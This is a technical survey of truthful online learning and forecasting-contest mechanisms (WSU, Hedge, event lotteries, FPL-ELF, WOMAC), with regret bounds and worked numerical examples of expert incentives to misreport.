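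*Incentive-compatible Bandits* (Zimmert and Marinov, 2024) states the general principle that an update is truthful if each expert's new share is a straight-line function of its proper loss, with a negative slope that the expert's report cannot affect. Hedge fails because its formula is exponential, and ordinary multiplicative weights fails because it divides each weight by the total.

Mortazavi and colleagues point out that WSU is the same as ML-Prod when all experts have the same learning rate. Pierre Gaillard and colleagues had already published ML-Prod in 2014 for other purposes.

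### Proof of the regret bound

Freeman and colleagues prove that WSU's regret over T rounds with K experts is at most 2√(T ln K). The proof tracks the best expert's share, which starts at 1/K and cannot exceed 1.

1. Let L be the best expert's loss minus the average loss in a given round. Its share is multiplied by 1 − ηL each round, so after T rounds it equals 1/K times the product of all these factors.
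2. This share is at most 1. Taking logarithms, the sum of ln(1 − ηL) over all rounds is at most ln K.
3. For any x up to ½, ln(1 − x) is at least −x − x². With η at most ½, it follows that −η ΣL − η² ΣL² ≤ ln K.
4. The average loss is the learner's expected loss, so −ΣL is the regret. Each L² is at most 1. Dividing by η gives

regret ≤ (ln K)/η + ηT.

Setting η = √(ln K / T) makes the two terms equal and gives a bound of 2√(T ln K). For 3 experts and 1,000 rounds, the bound is about 66, compared with 47 for Hedge. Exact truthfulness therefore makes the bound √2 times larger, but it still grows at the same rate in T and K. Because the experts report honestly, the bound also applies to belief regret.

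If T is not known in advance, the learner can start with a short horizon and, each time it runs out, restart with one twice as long. This multiplies the bound by about 3.4. If the loss is convex, as squared loss is, the learner can also use the share-weighted average of the reports instead of copying one expert. Neither change affects the incentives. Freeman and colleagues leave open whether a truthful algorithm can match Hedge's ln K regret under squared loss.

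### When the learner sees only one report

Mortazavi and colleagues motivate bandit feedback with the example of a forecasting agency that can afford only one forecaster per event. The chosen forecaster researches the question and forms a belief only after the agency pays a fixed fee, say $1,000. The others do no work and report nothing. Forecasters want to be hired again, so each one cares about its chance of being selected in the future.

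WSU cannot use EXP3's estimated losses unchanged. EXP3 estimates the chosen expert's loss by dividing it by the expert's chance of selection. Suppose the learner chooses an expert with a 2% share, and its loss is 1. The estimated loss is 50 and the average weighted by share is 1, so with η = 0.05 the update multiplies the expert's share by 1 − 0.05 × 49 = −1.45, which makes the share negative and therefore meaningless. EXP3 avoids this because it multiplies weights by an exponential, which is always positive.

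Freeman and colleagues' bandit version, WSU-UX, adds uniform exploration. With probability γ the learner picks an expert completely at random, and otherwise it follows the shares. Every expert then has at least a γ/K chance of selection, so no estimated loss exceeds K/γ, and the shares stay valid as long as ηK/γ is at most ½. The experts can't influence the random part, so the algorithm remains truthful. Its regret is at most

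γT + ηKT/γ + (ln K)/η + 2ηKT.

The first term is the added loss from exploring, and the third is the added loss from learning slowly. The second comes from noise in the loss estimates for the best expert, whom the learner may choose very rarely. With the best settings of η and γ, the bound is 2(4T)^(2/3)(K ln K)^(1/3). For 3 experts and 100,000 rounds, this is about 16,200, or 0.16 per round, while the bound for EXP3 is about 812.

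The linear update that makes WSU-UX truthful also makes noise more harmful. If an expert's share rises by 50% and then falls by 50%, it ends at 75% of where it began. Under an exponential update, equal and opposite changes in the estimated loss cancel exactly. Noisy estimates therefore lower an expert's share in WSU-UX even when they are correct on average, and the effect is largest for experts the learner rarely chooses.

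### The lower bound for WSU-UX

Mortazavi and colleagues used a simple sequence of losses for two experts to show that the T^(2/3) bound reflects a weakness of the algorithm, not of the proof. For the first 1% of the rounds, expert 1 has a loss of 1 and expert 2 has a loss of 0. In all later rounds the losses are reversed, so expert 1 is far better overall.

During the first phase, expert 1's share collapses and the learner picks it almost only when exploring. Each time this happens, its estimated loss is close to 2/γ, so the estimates are very noisy. Most of the technical work in the proof goes into showing that expert 1's share nevertheless recovers in the second phase. The regret is then at least

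c₁/η + c₂ηKT/γ + c₃γT,

where c₁, c₂ and c₃ are positive constants. Multiplying the three terms together cancels η and γ and leaves a constant times KT². At least one term must therefore be of order T^(2/3) or larger, however the designer sets η and γ. This argument covers the range in which η is at least T^(−2/3) and γ is at most T^(−1/3). Outside that range, the algorithm either learns too slowly or explores too much, and either fault alone costs regret of order T^(2/3).

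The result concerns only the WSU-UX algorithm. Mortazavi and colleagues left open whether a different truthful algorithm could reach √T regret, although they considered WSU-UX a natural choice because truthfulness leaves so few alternatives.

### Truthful algorithms that reach √T

Zimmert and Marinov answered the question within the year in *PRODuctive bandits*, the published version of their paper. They showed that a small change to WSU-UX gives a truthful algorithm with regret of order √T under bandit feedback.

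Before the update, the learner multiplies the chosen expert's loss by 1 − η/q, where q is the probability with which it chose that expert. With η = 0.01, an expert that had a 5% chance of selection gets a 20% discount, so a loss of 0.5 counts as 0.4. Experts with a high chance of selection get almost no discount. The discount offsets the effect of noisy estimates and brings the update closer to Hedge. An exact correction would involve the square of the loss, which would give experts a reason to misreport, so Zimmert and Marinov use a correction that is slightly too large but keeps the update linear in the loss.

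The discount factor must stay positive, because an expert with a negative factor would gain by increasing its loss. The exploration rate in the theorem, γ = ηK/2, is too low to guarantee this. It also conflicts with the condition that ηK/γ be at most ½, so it is probably a mistake. Setting γ = 2ηK satisfies the condition and does not change the order of the regret.

A second algorithm, LB-Prod, needs neither exploration nor estimated losses. The chosen expert gives up part of its share in proportion to its actual loss, and the other experts divide this amount in proportion to the squares of their shares. Suppose the shares are 50%, 30% and 20%, η is 0.1, and the learner chooses the second expert, whose loss is 0.4. The new shares are 50.8%, 29.1% and 20.1%. A third algorithm, TS-Prod, has the best guarantee. When losses are drawn at random from a fixed distribution and one expert is clearly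 best, the algorithm's regret grows only with the logarithm of T.

| Algorithm | Feedback | Truthful for next-round share | Order of worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge | full | no | √(T ln K) |
| WSU | full | yes | √(T ln K) |
| EXP3 | bandit | no | √(KT ln K) |
| WSU-UX | bandit | yes | T^(2/3)(K ln K)^(1/3) |
| WSU-UX with discount | bandit | yes | √(KT ln K) |
| LB-Prod | bandit | yes | √(KT ln T) |
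| TS-Prod | bandit | yes | √(KT) |

For experts who care only about the next round, truthfulness therefore does not change how regret grows with T under either kind of feedback. Experts who look further ahead require different algorithms, such as those of Komiyama and colleagues.

### A comparison on football forecasts

Freeman and colleagues tested their algorithms on data from FiveThirtyEight's public contest to forecast National Football League games. More than 15,000 people took part in each of the 2018–19 and 2019–20 seasons, but only 302 in the first season and 375 in the second forecast all 267 games. For each group size, the researchers drew ten groups from these forecasters, ran every algorithm 50 times on each group, and measured squared loss.

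WSU had almost the same regret as ordinary multiplicative weights, and Hedge had lower regret than both. Under bandit feedback, WSU-UX had only slightly higher regret than EXP3, a much smaller difference than the bounds suggest. This is consistent with the later lower bound, which depends on a sequence of losses designed to give the algorithm high regret.

The test reused existing reports and observed no strategic behaviour. The forecasters had submitted their numbers to FiveThirtyEight's own leaderboard, and each algorithm received the same numbers whether or not it rewarded honesty. The comparison therefore shows only that the truthful rules were slightly less accurate when reports stayed fixed. It cannot measure the benefit of honest reports, because the forecasters had no chance to respond to the algorithms. The sample was also unusual, since only about 2% of the participants completed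 a season.

### Choosing several experts at once

Many contests reward a group of forecasters instead of a single winner. *No-Regret Online Prediction with Strategic Experts* (Sadeghi and Fazel, 2023) gives the example of a 2023 Kaggle competition on college basketball that paid prizes to the top eight. In the paper's model, the learner picks m of the K experts each round, and each expert wants to maximise its chance of being picked.

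The learner could run WSU by treating every possible group as one expert. This is truthful if the learner values a group by its members' average accuracy, but it is rarely practical because there are so many groups (100 experts form about 75 million groups of 5). Sadeghi and Fazel instead run m copies of WSU, each of which picks one member of the group. The regret is of order √(mT ln K), plus a smaller term. They also study a method that adds random noise to each expert's total loss and picks the m experts with the lowest totals. Its regret bound avoids the factor of √m, but the method is only approximately truthful.

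They also apply the m-copy algorithm to a second goal, in which one accurate forecaster is enough. The group's value is 1 minus the product of its members' losses, and each expert earns credit for how much it adds to the value of the members already picked. According to their theorem, the algorithm is truthful in this case too, but this appears to be wrong. Suppose the first member reported 0. If the event does not happen, that member's loss is zero, so the product is already zero and a second member can add nothing. The second member can therefore earn credit only if the event happens, and it does best to report 1, whatever it believes. The value of a low loss depends on the outcome, as it does with division by the total weight.

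Sadeghi and Fazel compared the two methods for the average-accuracy goal using forecasts from the 2022–23 football season. They drew groups of 20 and 100 from the 274 people who forecast all 284 games, and the learner picked five experts each time. To represent misreporting under the noise-based method, they added random errors to the real forecasts, up to the largest misreport that could benefit an expert under their theory. The two methods had similar regret. Random errors only roughly approximate strategic misreporting, because an expert who lies for gain would shift its report in a particular direction.

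## What changes when experts plan ahead or only the winner is rewarded?

WSU keeps experts honest only if they care about nothing beyond the next round. An expert who plans further ahead can gain by misreporting, although the gains in the known examples are tiny. The incentive to misreport is much larger in a contest where only the best total score wins a prize.

### A forward-looking expert under WSU

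Freeman and colleagues give an example with two experts who each start with a 50% share. They forecast two events under squared loss, and expert 1 cares only about its share in the third round. Its beliefs are 0.7 and 0.6, and it expects its rival to report 0.4 and then 0. With two experts, the WSU update becomes

new share = π + ηπ(1 − π) × (rival's loss − own loss),

where π is the expert's current share.

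Suppose expert 1 is honest. In the first round, its loss is 0.27 below its rival's if the event happens and 0.33 above if it doesn't. The expert believes the event has probability 0.7, so it expects an advantage of 0.7 × 0.27 − 0.3 × 0.33 = 0.09. In the second round, it expects an advantage of 0.36. The amount this second advantage adds to its share π is proportional to π(1 − π), which is largest when π is ½. Any movement away from ½ in the first round, up or down, therefore reduces what the expert can gain in the second.

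Reporting 0.699 in the first round brings expert 1 slightly closer to its rival and makes that movement slightly smaller. Its expected share in the third round is

- 0.5 + 0.1125η − 0.00188325η³ if it reports 0.7
- 0.5 + 0.11249975η − 0.00187192η³ if it reports 0.699.

The misreport raises the expected share when η is above about 0.149. (The paper mistakenly prints η² in the first formula and 0.0703 as the threshold.) With η = 0.5, the gain is 1.3 parts in a million, and the best misreport, about 0.694, gains 4 parts in a million. A smaller η makes the best misreport smaller but never removes it. Freeman and colleagues left open whether larger gains are possible in other games, or whether WSU is always approximately truthful.

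### Contests with one prize

Most forecasting contests add up each expert's scores over all events and give a prize only to the expert with the highest total. Each event's score is usually 1 minus the squared loss.

*Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) describes a contest on one event with a true probability of 0.5. Alice reports 0.5, Bob 0.9 and Charlie 0.1. Alice is by far the best forecaster but cannot win, because Bob is closest if the event happens and Charlie is closest if it does not. If she reports 0 or 1 instead, she wins half the time.

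Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, modelled experts who receive a proper score and also want to beat a rival. They found that such an expert should typically exaggerate towards 0 or 1. Suppose an expert believes that an event has an 80% chance and expects its rival to report 0.9. If it honestly reports 0.8, it wins only if the event does not happen, which it thinks has a 20% chance. If it reports 0.91, it thinks it has an 80% chance of winning. Exaggerating raises its expected squared loss by only 0.11² = 0.0121. At $100 per point of score, that costs the expert an expected $1.21, so a bonus of a little over $2 for winning is enough to make it exaggerate.

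A decision maker who understands these incentives can partly undo the damage by revising the exaggerated reports, and Lichtendahl and Winkler show how. Exaggeration can even help. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* cites later work by Lichtendahl and others in which a simple average of exaggerated forecasts is more accurate than a simple average of honest ones. In their model, experts share some public information, and a simple average of honest forecasts gives that information too much weight. But more sophisticated ways of combining forecasts usually do better than a simple average, and they can make use of honest reports.

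Changing the scoring formula cannot fully solve the problem. Jens Witkowski and colleagues prove in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* that no contest without a random element can make honesty strictly the best strategy in every case. In a contest on one event, with the rivals' reports fixed, an expert's report can have only four results: it wins whatever happens, only if the event happens, only if it does not, or never. There are infinitely many possible beliefs, so many different reports must lead to the same result, and an expert whose honest report is one of these loses nothing by submitting another. The same argument applies to any finite number of events.

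### Does a long contest make everyone honest?

Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2025) proved in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* that these incentives do not always fade as the number of events grows, contrary to a common view among contest organisers. In their counterexample, the best expert misreports by moving its forecasts towards those of its rivals, which they call hedging.

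Suppose every event has a true probability of either 10% or 90%, with equal chances. One expert knows which it is, and its rivals know only that the two are equally likely, so they believe 50%. To keep the arithmetic simple, relabel the outcomes so that the true probability is always 10%. If the rivals are honest, each has a loss of 0.25 on every event. The informed expert has these losses:

| | Report 0.1 (honest) | Report 0.3 (hedged) |
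|---|---|---|
| Loss if the event does not happen | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Loss if the event happens | 0.81 | 0.49 |
| Expected loss per event | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| Wins if the share of events that happen is below | 30% | 40% |
| Chance of winning with 9 events | 94.7% | 99.2% |

The informed expert expects to be far ahead and can lose only through a run of unlikely outcomes. Hedging reduces its expected lead but protects it against such a run.

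Monroe and colleagues prove more generally that if all experts report close to their beliefs and there are enough events, the informed expert does better by reporting the midpoint between its belief and 50%. The midpoint report wins under every pattern of outcomes where the nearly honest report wins, and under some others. The contest therefore has no approximately truthful equilibrium in this setting, however many events the organisers add.

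The misreport does not shrink, but the expert's gain from it does. With 25 events, an honest informed expert already wins about 99.8% of the time, so hedging can add at most 0.2 percentage points. An expert who finds misreporting even slightly troublesome might not bother. The best expert also still wins, and Monroe and colleagues conjecture that highest-score contests reliably pick a good winner even when reports are far from honest. The counterexample therefore matters most to organisers who want to use the forecasts, rather than only pick a winner.

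It is also unclear how everyone would behave in this setting, because the uninformed rivals have their own reasons to misreport. In the equilibrium for one event and two experts, the informed expert reports 0 and its rival picks 0 or 1 at random. The informed expert then wins 70% of the time. Monroe and colleagues worked out equilibria for one or two events, but nobody has found them for longer contests.

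They also found conditions under which two experts will be approximately truthful. An expert's chance of winning depends on its score on each event. If this relationship were exactly linear, an expert with a proper score would do best by reporting honestly, as under WSU. Suppose instead that the chance of winning stays within e of a line with slope β. A misreport of size d lowers the expected score by d², which lowers the linear part of the chance of winning by βd². The deviation from the line can offset this by at most 2e, so no misreport larger than √(2e/β) can improve the expert's chance of winning.

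The relationship is close to a straight line when the final result is uncertain. The theorem requires each expert to believe that the difference between the two total scores has a standard deviation σ above 4, and that its own chance of winning is roughly between 20% and 80%. The largest profitable misreport then shrinks in proportion to 1/√σ. Since σ grows no faster than the square root of the number of events, halving the misreport takes at least 16 times as many events.

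These conditions are in tension. Suppose the score difference on each event has a standard deviation of 0.3, and one expert is better by 0.01 per event. After 400 events, its expected lead is 4 and the standard deviation of that lead is 6, so it wins about 75% of the time. After 2,500 events, the expected lead is 25 and the standard deviation is 15, so it wins about 95% of the time. With odds this uneven, the weaker expert has a reason to take risks and the stronger one has a reason to hedge.

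With more than two experts, each has to beat the best of the others, so exaggerating may again be worthwhile even when they are evenly matched. Monroe and colleagues suggest that organisers reveal less on the leaderboard during the contest, because experts who know they are far ahead or behind have the strongest incentives to misreport.

### Event lotteries

Since a contest without a random element cannot always reward honesty, Witkowski and colleagues award the prize by lottery. In their Event Lotteries Forecasting Competition Mechanism (ELF), each of n experts wins the lottery for an event with probability

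(1/n) × (1 + own score − average score of the others).

Suppose three experts report a 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2 chance of rain, and it rains. Their scores are 0.99, 0.91 and 0.36, so they win with probabilities of 45.2%, 41.2% and 13.7%. Before rounding, the probabilities always add up to 1. Honesty maximises an expert's chance of winning for the same reason as in the wagering mechanism behind WSU. The idea of subtracting the rivals' average score comes from a payment rule that Kilgour and Gerchak (2004) proposed in *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules*.

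For a contest with many events, the simplest version of ELF picks one event at random and gives the prize to the winner of that event's lottery. Experts still do best by reporting truthfully, however strongly the events are related, but the method is poor at finding the best expert. With n experts, none can have more than a 2/n chance of winning, so the best of 100 experts wins at most 2% of the time.

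The independent-event version, I-ELF, is better at this:

1. Every expert reports a probability for every event.
2. After the outcomes are known, the organiser runs a separate ELF lottery for each event and gives the winner one point.
3. The expert with the most points wins the prize, and a random draw settles any tie.

An expert that raises its chance of winning a point also raises its chance of winning the prize, so it should be honest about each event. This reasoning requires belief independence, meaning that learning about one event does not change an expert's beliefs about another. The expert may still believe that a rival knows more about a particular event.

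I-ELF can need very many events because each point carries so little information. If one expert in a contest of 100 is always certain and right, and the other 99 are always certain and wrong, the first expert still has only a 2% chance of winning each point. Each of the others has a chance of just under 1%, and with so many of them, one may get lucky and collect more points than the expert who is always right.

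Frongillo and colleagues measure an expert's accuracy as 1 minus the average squared gap between its beliefs and the true probabilities. To select an expert within ε of the best with probability 1 − δ, they prove that I-ELF needs at most

5(n − 1)/ε² × ln(4(n − 1)/δ)

events. With 100 experts, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 444,000 events. The earlier bound of Witkowski and colleagues gives 17.6 million. Frongillo and colleagues also prove that the number must grow at least in proportion to n ln n. If all the experts were honest, simply choosing the highest score would need at most 2 ln(n/δ)/ε², or about 1,520 events.

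### Approximate truthfulness with Hedge

To reduce the number of events, Frongillo and colleagues give up exact truthfulness. They select the winner with a method called Follow the Regularized Leader (FTRL). Choosing the highest total score is very sensitive, because a tiny change in one report can decide who wins. FTRL instead chooses the probabilities π of selecting each expert that maximise

η × (expected total score of the selected expert) − R(π),

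where the regulariser R(π) penalises putting too much probability on a few experts. When R is the negative entropy, Σπ ln π, the result is Hedge: each expert wins with a probability proportional to exp(η × total score). (Frongillo and colleagues call this rule Multiplicative Weights.)

Hedge is not exactly truthful, but a small η limits how far an expert will go. Let A₁ be the rate at which a higher score on an event raises the expert's chance of winning if the event happens, and let A₀ be the same rate if it does not. An expert with belief b, who knows everything about the other events, does best to report

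bA₁ / (bA₁ + (1 − b)A₀).

If the two rates were equal, the expert would report its belief, b. Under Hedge, one event changes each total score by at most 1, so the ratio of the rates stays between exp(−3η) and exp(3η). With η = 0.05, an expert with belief 0.7 will therefore report between about 0.67 and 0.73.

Experts do not know the other outcomes in advance, but the limits are the same for all of them. So any report more than 4η from their belief is worse than some other report, whatever their rivals do. The guarantee requires only that experts avoid such reports, not that they reach an equilibrium.

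This is stronger than saying that lies gain little. An organiser could make every lie nearly worthless by picking the winner at random 99% of the time and by highest score otherwise, but the experts' best reports would be just as exaggerated as before.

Frongillo and colleagues set η to ε/40 to find a good expert. Misreporting then changes an expert's average score by at most ε/5. With enough events, luck changes it by at most another ε/5, and the random choice picks someone at most ε/5 below the leader. The first two errors can each count twice, once for the best expert and once for the winner, so the total is at most ε. This takes at most 200 ln(2n/δ)/ε² events.

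With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the bounds are as follows:

| Experts | Highest score, if all are honest | I-ELF | Hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,060 | 29,600 | 119,800 |
| 100 | 1,520 | 444,000 | 166,000 |
| 10,000 | 2,440 | 68 million | 258,000 |

Every rule needs at least on the order of ln(n)/ε² events, even if it knows every expert's beliefs, so Hedge is as good as possible apart from a constant factor. But that constant is large. For 100 experts, the Hedge bound is about 109 times the bound for honest experts, and for 10 experts, I-ELF has the better guarantee. For comparison, a 2017 Kaggle basketball contest had 442 experts and the equivalent of 2,278 yes-or-no events. These guarantees are upper bounds on the number of events needed, so fewer may be enough in practice. However, ε = 0.1 is a loose target, because if the best expert is perfect, an expert whose belief is wrong by 0.3 on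 every event still counts as close enough.

These results assume that events are independent. *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (Frongillo, Lladser and colleagues, 2025) extends the guarantee for Hedge to cases where each event is strongly correlated with up to b others and weakly correlated with the rest. The guarantee then requires on the order of b² ln(n)/ε² events.

### Hedge with forward-looking experts

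The same argument applies to repeated prediction, where the learner selects an expert in every round. Frongillo and colleagues allow experts to have any pattern of preferences over later rounds. A large misreport lowers the expert's chance of selection in every later round, so it is a mistake whichever rounds the expert cares about.

Under squared loss, the belief regret of Hedge is at most

10ηT + (ln K)/η.

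Misreporting accounts for 8ηT of the first term. The best η gives a bound of 2√(10T ln K). For 3 experts and 1,000 rounds, the bound is about 210, compared with 66 for WSU when experts care only about the next round. This η is about 0.01, so experts' reports stay within about 0.04 of their beliefs.

A learner can therefore use a standard algorithm and still do nearly as well as the best expert's true beliefs in the long run. However, the proof assumes that rivals' future reports are fixed, so it does not cover experts who respond to what their rivals reported in earlier rounds.

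### FPL-ELF

Freeman and colleagues had tried to make forward-looking experts exactly truthful by running event lotteries repeatedly. In each round, the learner reruns the lotteries for all past events and selects the expert with the most points.

I-ELF does not work for this purpose. Suppose one of two experts always reports 1 and the other always reports 0. The one who is right wins the point with certainty, so the lottery is not random. If the outcomes alternate, the learner picks at random when the experts are tied and otherwise picks the one about to be wrong. Over 1,000 rounds, its expected loss is 750, while each expert's loss is 500.

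Their variant, ELF-X, subtracts the average score of all the experts, including the one whose chance it is calculating. In this example the correct expert wins the point 75% of the time instead of always. Forward-looking experts have no incentive to misreport under ELF-X, but Freeman and colleagues could not prove that it has no regret. On the football forecasts they used to test WSU, ELF-X's regret seemed to shrink but was higher than WSU's, especially with many experts. They expected WSU to be better in practice even with forward-looking experts, because the gains from misreporting in their examples were small.

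Komiyama and colleagues solved the theoretical problem in 2025 with FPL-ELF, the first exactly truthful algorithm with no regret for forward-looking experts. (FPL stands for Follow the Perturbed Leader, the name for methods that add random noise to past losses, like the one that Sadeghi and Fazel studied.) Points in this algorithm are bad, and its authors call them "sad points". In each round, the learner does the following:

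1. For every past round, it picks one of the K experts at random as a candidate.
2. It gives the candidate a sad point with probability ½ + ¼ℓ, where ℓ is the candidate's loss in that past round.
3. It selects the expert with the fewest sad points, using a small random number to break ties.
4. After the new outcome is known, it discards all the points and draws them again for the next selection.

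In the example with forecasts of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2 on a rainy day, the losses are 0.01, 0.09 and 0.64. At most one expert receives a sad point for that day. The three experts' probabilities of receiving it are 16.8%, 17.4% and 22%, which leaves a 43.8% chance that nobody does.

An expert can lower its chance of a sad point only by lowering its expected loss, and its report does not affect its rivals' chances. Having fewer sad points makes it more likely to be selected in any later round, so honesty is best whichever rounds it cares about. Redrawing the points ensures that an expert always has a reason to be honest. If the points stayed fixed, an expert two points behind with one round left could not catch up, whatever it reported.

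The regret bound comes from treating the points as noisy losses. A past round gives an expert a sad point with probability (½ + ¼ℓ)/K. Multiplying the point by 4K and subtracting 2 therefore gives a number whose average is

4K × (½ + ¼ℓ)/K − 2 = ℓ.

The learner effectively follows the leader on losses with added noise. The noise variance is about 8K to 12K per round, so over T rounds its standard deviation is of order √(TK). Komiyama and colleagues prove the regret is at most of order √(TK) log T. Without incentives, the best possible order is √(T ln K). For 100 experts, √K is 10 and √(ln K) is about 2.1.

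The regret is higher because the learner uses only one expert's loss from each past round. It could learn faster by giving every expert a separate chance of a sad point, but all those chances would depend on the same outcome. The value of avoiding a point would then depend on how many rivals were likely to receive one, and experts would again have a reason to misreport. Komiyama and colleagues suspect that any truthful algorithm for forward-looking experts must have regret of at least order √(TK), but they have not proved it. They think a better proof could remove the log T factor.

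Under bandit feedback, their algorithm randomly sets aside a fraction ε of the rounds for exploration. In those rounds, it picks an expert at random, and it awards sad points using only the losses it observes in those rounds. In all other rounds, it selects the expert with the fewest points. With 3 experts and 100,000 rounds, the recommended ε is about 3%. The regret is of order T^(2/3)K^(1/3) log T, which was the first no-regret guarantee for forward-looking experts under bandit feedback. An expert's report affects the future only in exploration rounds, so experts must not know whether a round is for exploration when they report.

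### WOMAC

Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025) write in *WOMAC* that, as far as they know, no significant contest has ever used ELF or the Hedge rule. They think one reason is that organisers do not want to choose winners partly at random. Their own mechanism, Wisdom of the Most Accurate Crowd (WOMAC), has no lottery.

They trace the incentive problem to noise in the outcomes. Suppose an event has a true probability of 5% but happens anyway. An expert who reported 0.06 has a squared loss of 0.88, while one who reported 0.5 has a loss of only 0.25. WOMAC replaces the outcome with an estimate of the true probability, based on the other experts' forecasts. For each expert and each event, it

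1. leaves out that expert's forecasts and that event
2. finds the combination of the other experts' forecasts that best fits the outcomes of the remaining events, for example an average of the most accurate ones
3. uses this combination to calculate a reference probability for the event that it left out
4. measures the squared distance between the expert's report and the reference.

The expert with the lowest total distance wins. If the reference in the example is 0.04, the two experts' losses are 0.0004 and 0.21, so the better forecaster wins.

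On existing forecasting data, WOMAC predicted experts' scores and ranks on new questions better than the usual scoring did. This supports using it to find skilled experts, but the data do not show how people would report if WOMAC chose the winner. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that a contest without a lottery can have an honest equilibrium if it scores experts against the true probabilities, under certain assumptions about how the experts' forecasts are distributed. They do not prove this for WOMAC, which uses only an estimate of those probabilities.

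The difference could matter to an expert with private information. Suppose it believes that the probability is 0.9 but expects the reference to be about 0.6, because its peers have not heard the news. It minimizes its expected distance from the reference by reporting 0.6. Witkowski and colleagues' impossibility result also applies to WOMAC, because WOMAC's winner depends only on the reports and a finite set of possible outcomes. WOMAC might still have an honest equilibrium, but honesty cannot be strictly the best strategy against every set of rival reports.

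### Choosing between exact and approximate truthfulness

For repeated prediction with forward-looking experts, the main choice is between Hedge with a small learning rate and FPL-ELF:

| | Hedge | FPL-ELF |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | reports within 4η of beliefs | exact |
| Order of belief regret, full feedback | √(T ln K) | √(TK) log T |
| Order of belief regret, bandit feedback | no known bound | T^(2/3)K^(1/3) log T |
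| Loss covered by the proof | squared loss | any strictly proper loss from 0 to 1 |
| Rivals' reports, as the expert sees them | fixed in advance | uncertain, and possibly better informed about the current event |

If the learner has many experts and sees all their reports, Hedge is the better choice on these bounds, which already include the harm from misreporting. But Frongillo and colleagues acknowledge that with Hedge, experts may waste effort on strategy instead of improving their forecasts. They suggest choosing a smaller η to discourage this, though it slows learning.

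Experts already have little to gain from misreporting at the learning rates required for the regret bound. With η = 0.01, the best misreport on one event raises an expert's chance of selection in any later round by at most about 4 in a million. This is similar to the gain in the WSU example, and an expert would struggle to predict its rivals well enough to obtain it. Exact truthfulness matters more when η is large, as in a short contest, or when experts might misjudge how much they could gain.

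Both proofs exclude experts who use the outcome of one round to update their beliefs about later ones, so neither algorithm has a guarantee for such experts in repeated prediction. For example, a football forecaster who watches a team's first match will change their beliefs about its second, and an election forecaster who sees one state's result will revise their forecasts for others.

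## When does it pay to hold information back and reveal it later?

An expert gains by waiting if others will reveal what they know in the meantime and its own information is worth more when combined with theirs. If its information overlaps with theirs, waiting is a mistake, because the first expert to report collects most of the reward. Experts could not choose when to report in the algorithms discussed so far, because each had to report a number in every round.

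### A learner that lets experts stay silent

*Advancing subgroup fairness via sleeping experts* (Blum and Lykouris, 2019) uses a model in which each expert decides in every round whether to predict or "sleep". The learner chooses only among the experts who are awake, and aims to do nearly as well as each expert on the rounds when that expert was awake.

The Weighted-Score Update (WSU) of Freeman and colleagues extends easily to this model. A sleeping expert keeps its share π, and the others bet only against one another:

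π ← π(1 − η(ℓ − average loss of the awake experts)).

The shares still add up to 1, and the proof of WSU's regret bound still works if T counts only the rounds when the expert was awake.

Under this rule, an honest expert has no reason to stay silent. With squared loss, an expert with belief b expects a rival who reports p to lose (p − b)² more than an honest report would. The honest expert's expected new share is therefore

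π × [1 + η × average of (p − b)²],

where the average covers the awake experts in proportion to their shares. This is never less than π, which is what the expert would keep by sleeping. Suppose an expert has a 20% share and a belief of 0.7, its rivals all report 0.5, and η is 0.1. Speaking raises its expected share to 20.064%. The same holds for any proper loss, because by the expert's own belief no rival's report can have a lower expected loss than an honest one.

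The calculation treats the rivals' reports as fixed numbers that carry no information about the outcome. But an expert who thinks its rivals know more may prefer to sleep. Suppose two experts have equal shares, and one knows whether the event will happen while the other has no idea. If the uninformed expert honestly reports 0.5, its share falls from 50% to about 49.4%. Sleeping would do no harm here, because the expert has no information to add.

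The benchmark also assumes that each expert reports only once on each event, without first seeing the other reports. Most incentives to delay arise when this assumption doesn't hold.

### Hiding one of several predictors

A source that cares about the learner's accuracy rather than its own share can have a different reason to withhold information. Blum and Lykouris study groups that can give the learner prediction rules and that each want accurate predictions for their own members. They show that a group may gain by hiding one of its rules.

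Their example can be told as a story about a lender. Half of all applicants are students, and three rules are available:

| Rule | Loss on students | Loss on other applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Lender's general rule | 1 | 0 |
| Students' rule | 0.2 | sleeps |
| Rule from an association of all applicants | 0.2 | 0.2 |

If the association hides its rule, the learner soon uses the students' rule for students and the general rule for everyone else, and the average loss is 0.1. If the association reveals its rule, the learner uses it for at least half of the other applicants, and the average loss rises to at least 0.15.

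In this example, the learning algorithm, AdaNormalHedge, keeps a single record for each rule, so the general rule's failures with students count against it even where it is perfect. As a result, the association's mediocre rule looks better overall.

Running a separate multiplicative-weights algorithm for each combination of groups solves the problem. In the long run, each copy does about as well as the best rule for its combination and no better, so removing a rule cannot help anyone. But 20 overlapping groups can form about a million combinations, each of which needs its own copy. Blum and Lykouris left open whether an efficient algorithm could achieve the same result.

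### Market scoring rules

Delay becomes important when people take turns revising a shared forecast. The standard model is the market scoring rule, which the economist Robin Hanson designed for prediction markets. *Gaming Prediction Markets* (Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of a company whose employees bet on whether a product will launch on time. Any trader may replace the current forecast with a new one. Once the outcome is known, the trader receives the score of the new forecast minus the score of the forecast it replaced.

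The usual choice is the logarithmic score, c × ln p, where p is the forecast probability of the outcome that occurred and c sets the size of the payments. The examples below use c = 1. Suppose a market starts at 0.5, Ann raises the forecast to 0.6, Ben raises it to 0.8, and the event happens. Ann receives ln(0.6/0.5) = 0.18 and Ben receives ln(0.8/0.6) = 0.29. The total is ln(0.8/0.5) = 0.47, because the score of Ann's forecast cancels out.

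For the same reason, a trader can gain by waiting only if somebody else trades in the meantime. Otherwise, a trader who moves the forecast from 0.5 to 0.8 receives the same total in one step as in two, and the same today as next week.

A trader always does best to report honestly on its last move. It pays the score of the old forecast whatever it does, and under a proper scoring rule it expects the highest score for its new forecast by reporting what it believes. A trader therefore has a reason to withhold information or mislead others only if it can trade again later.

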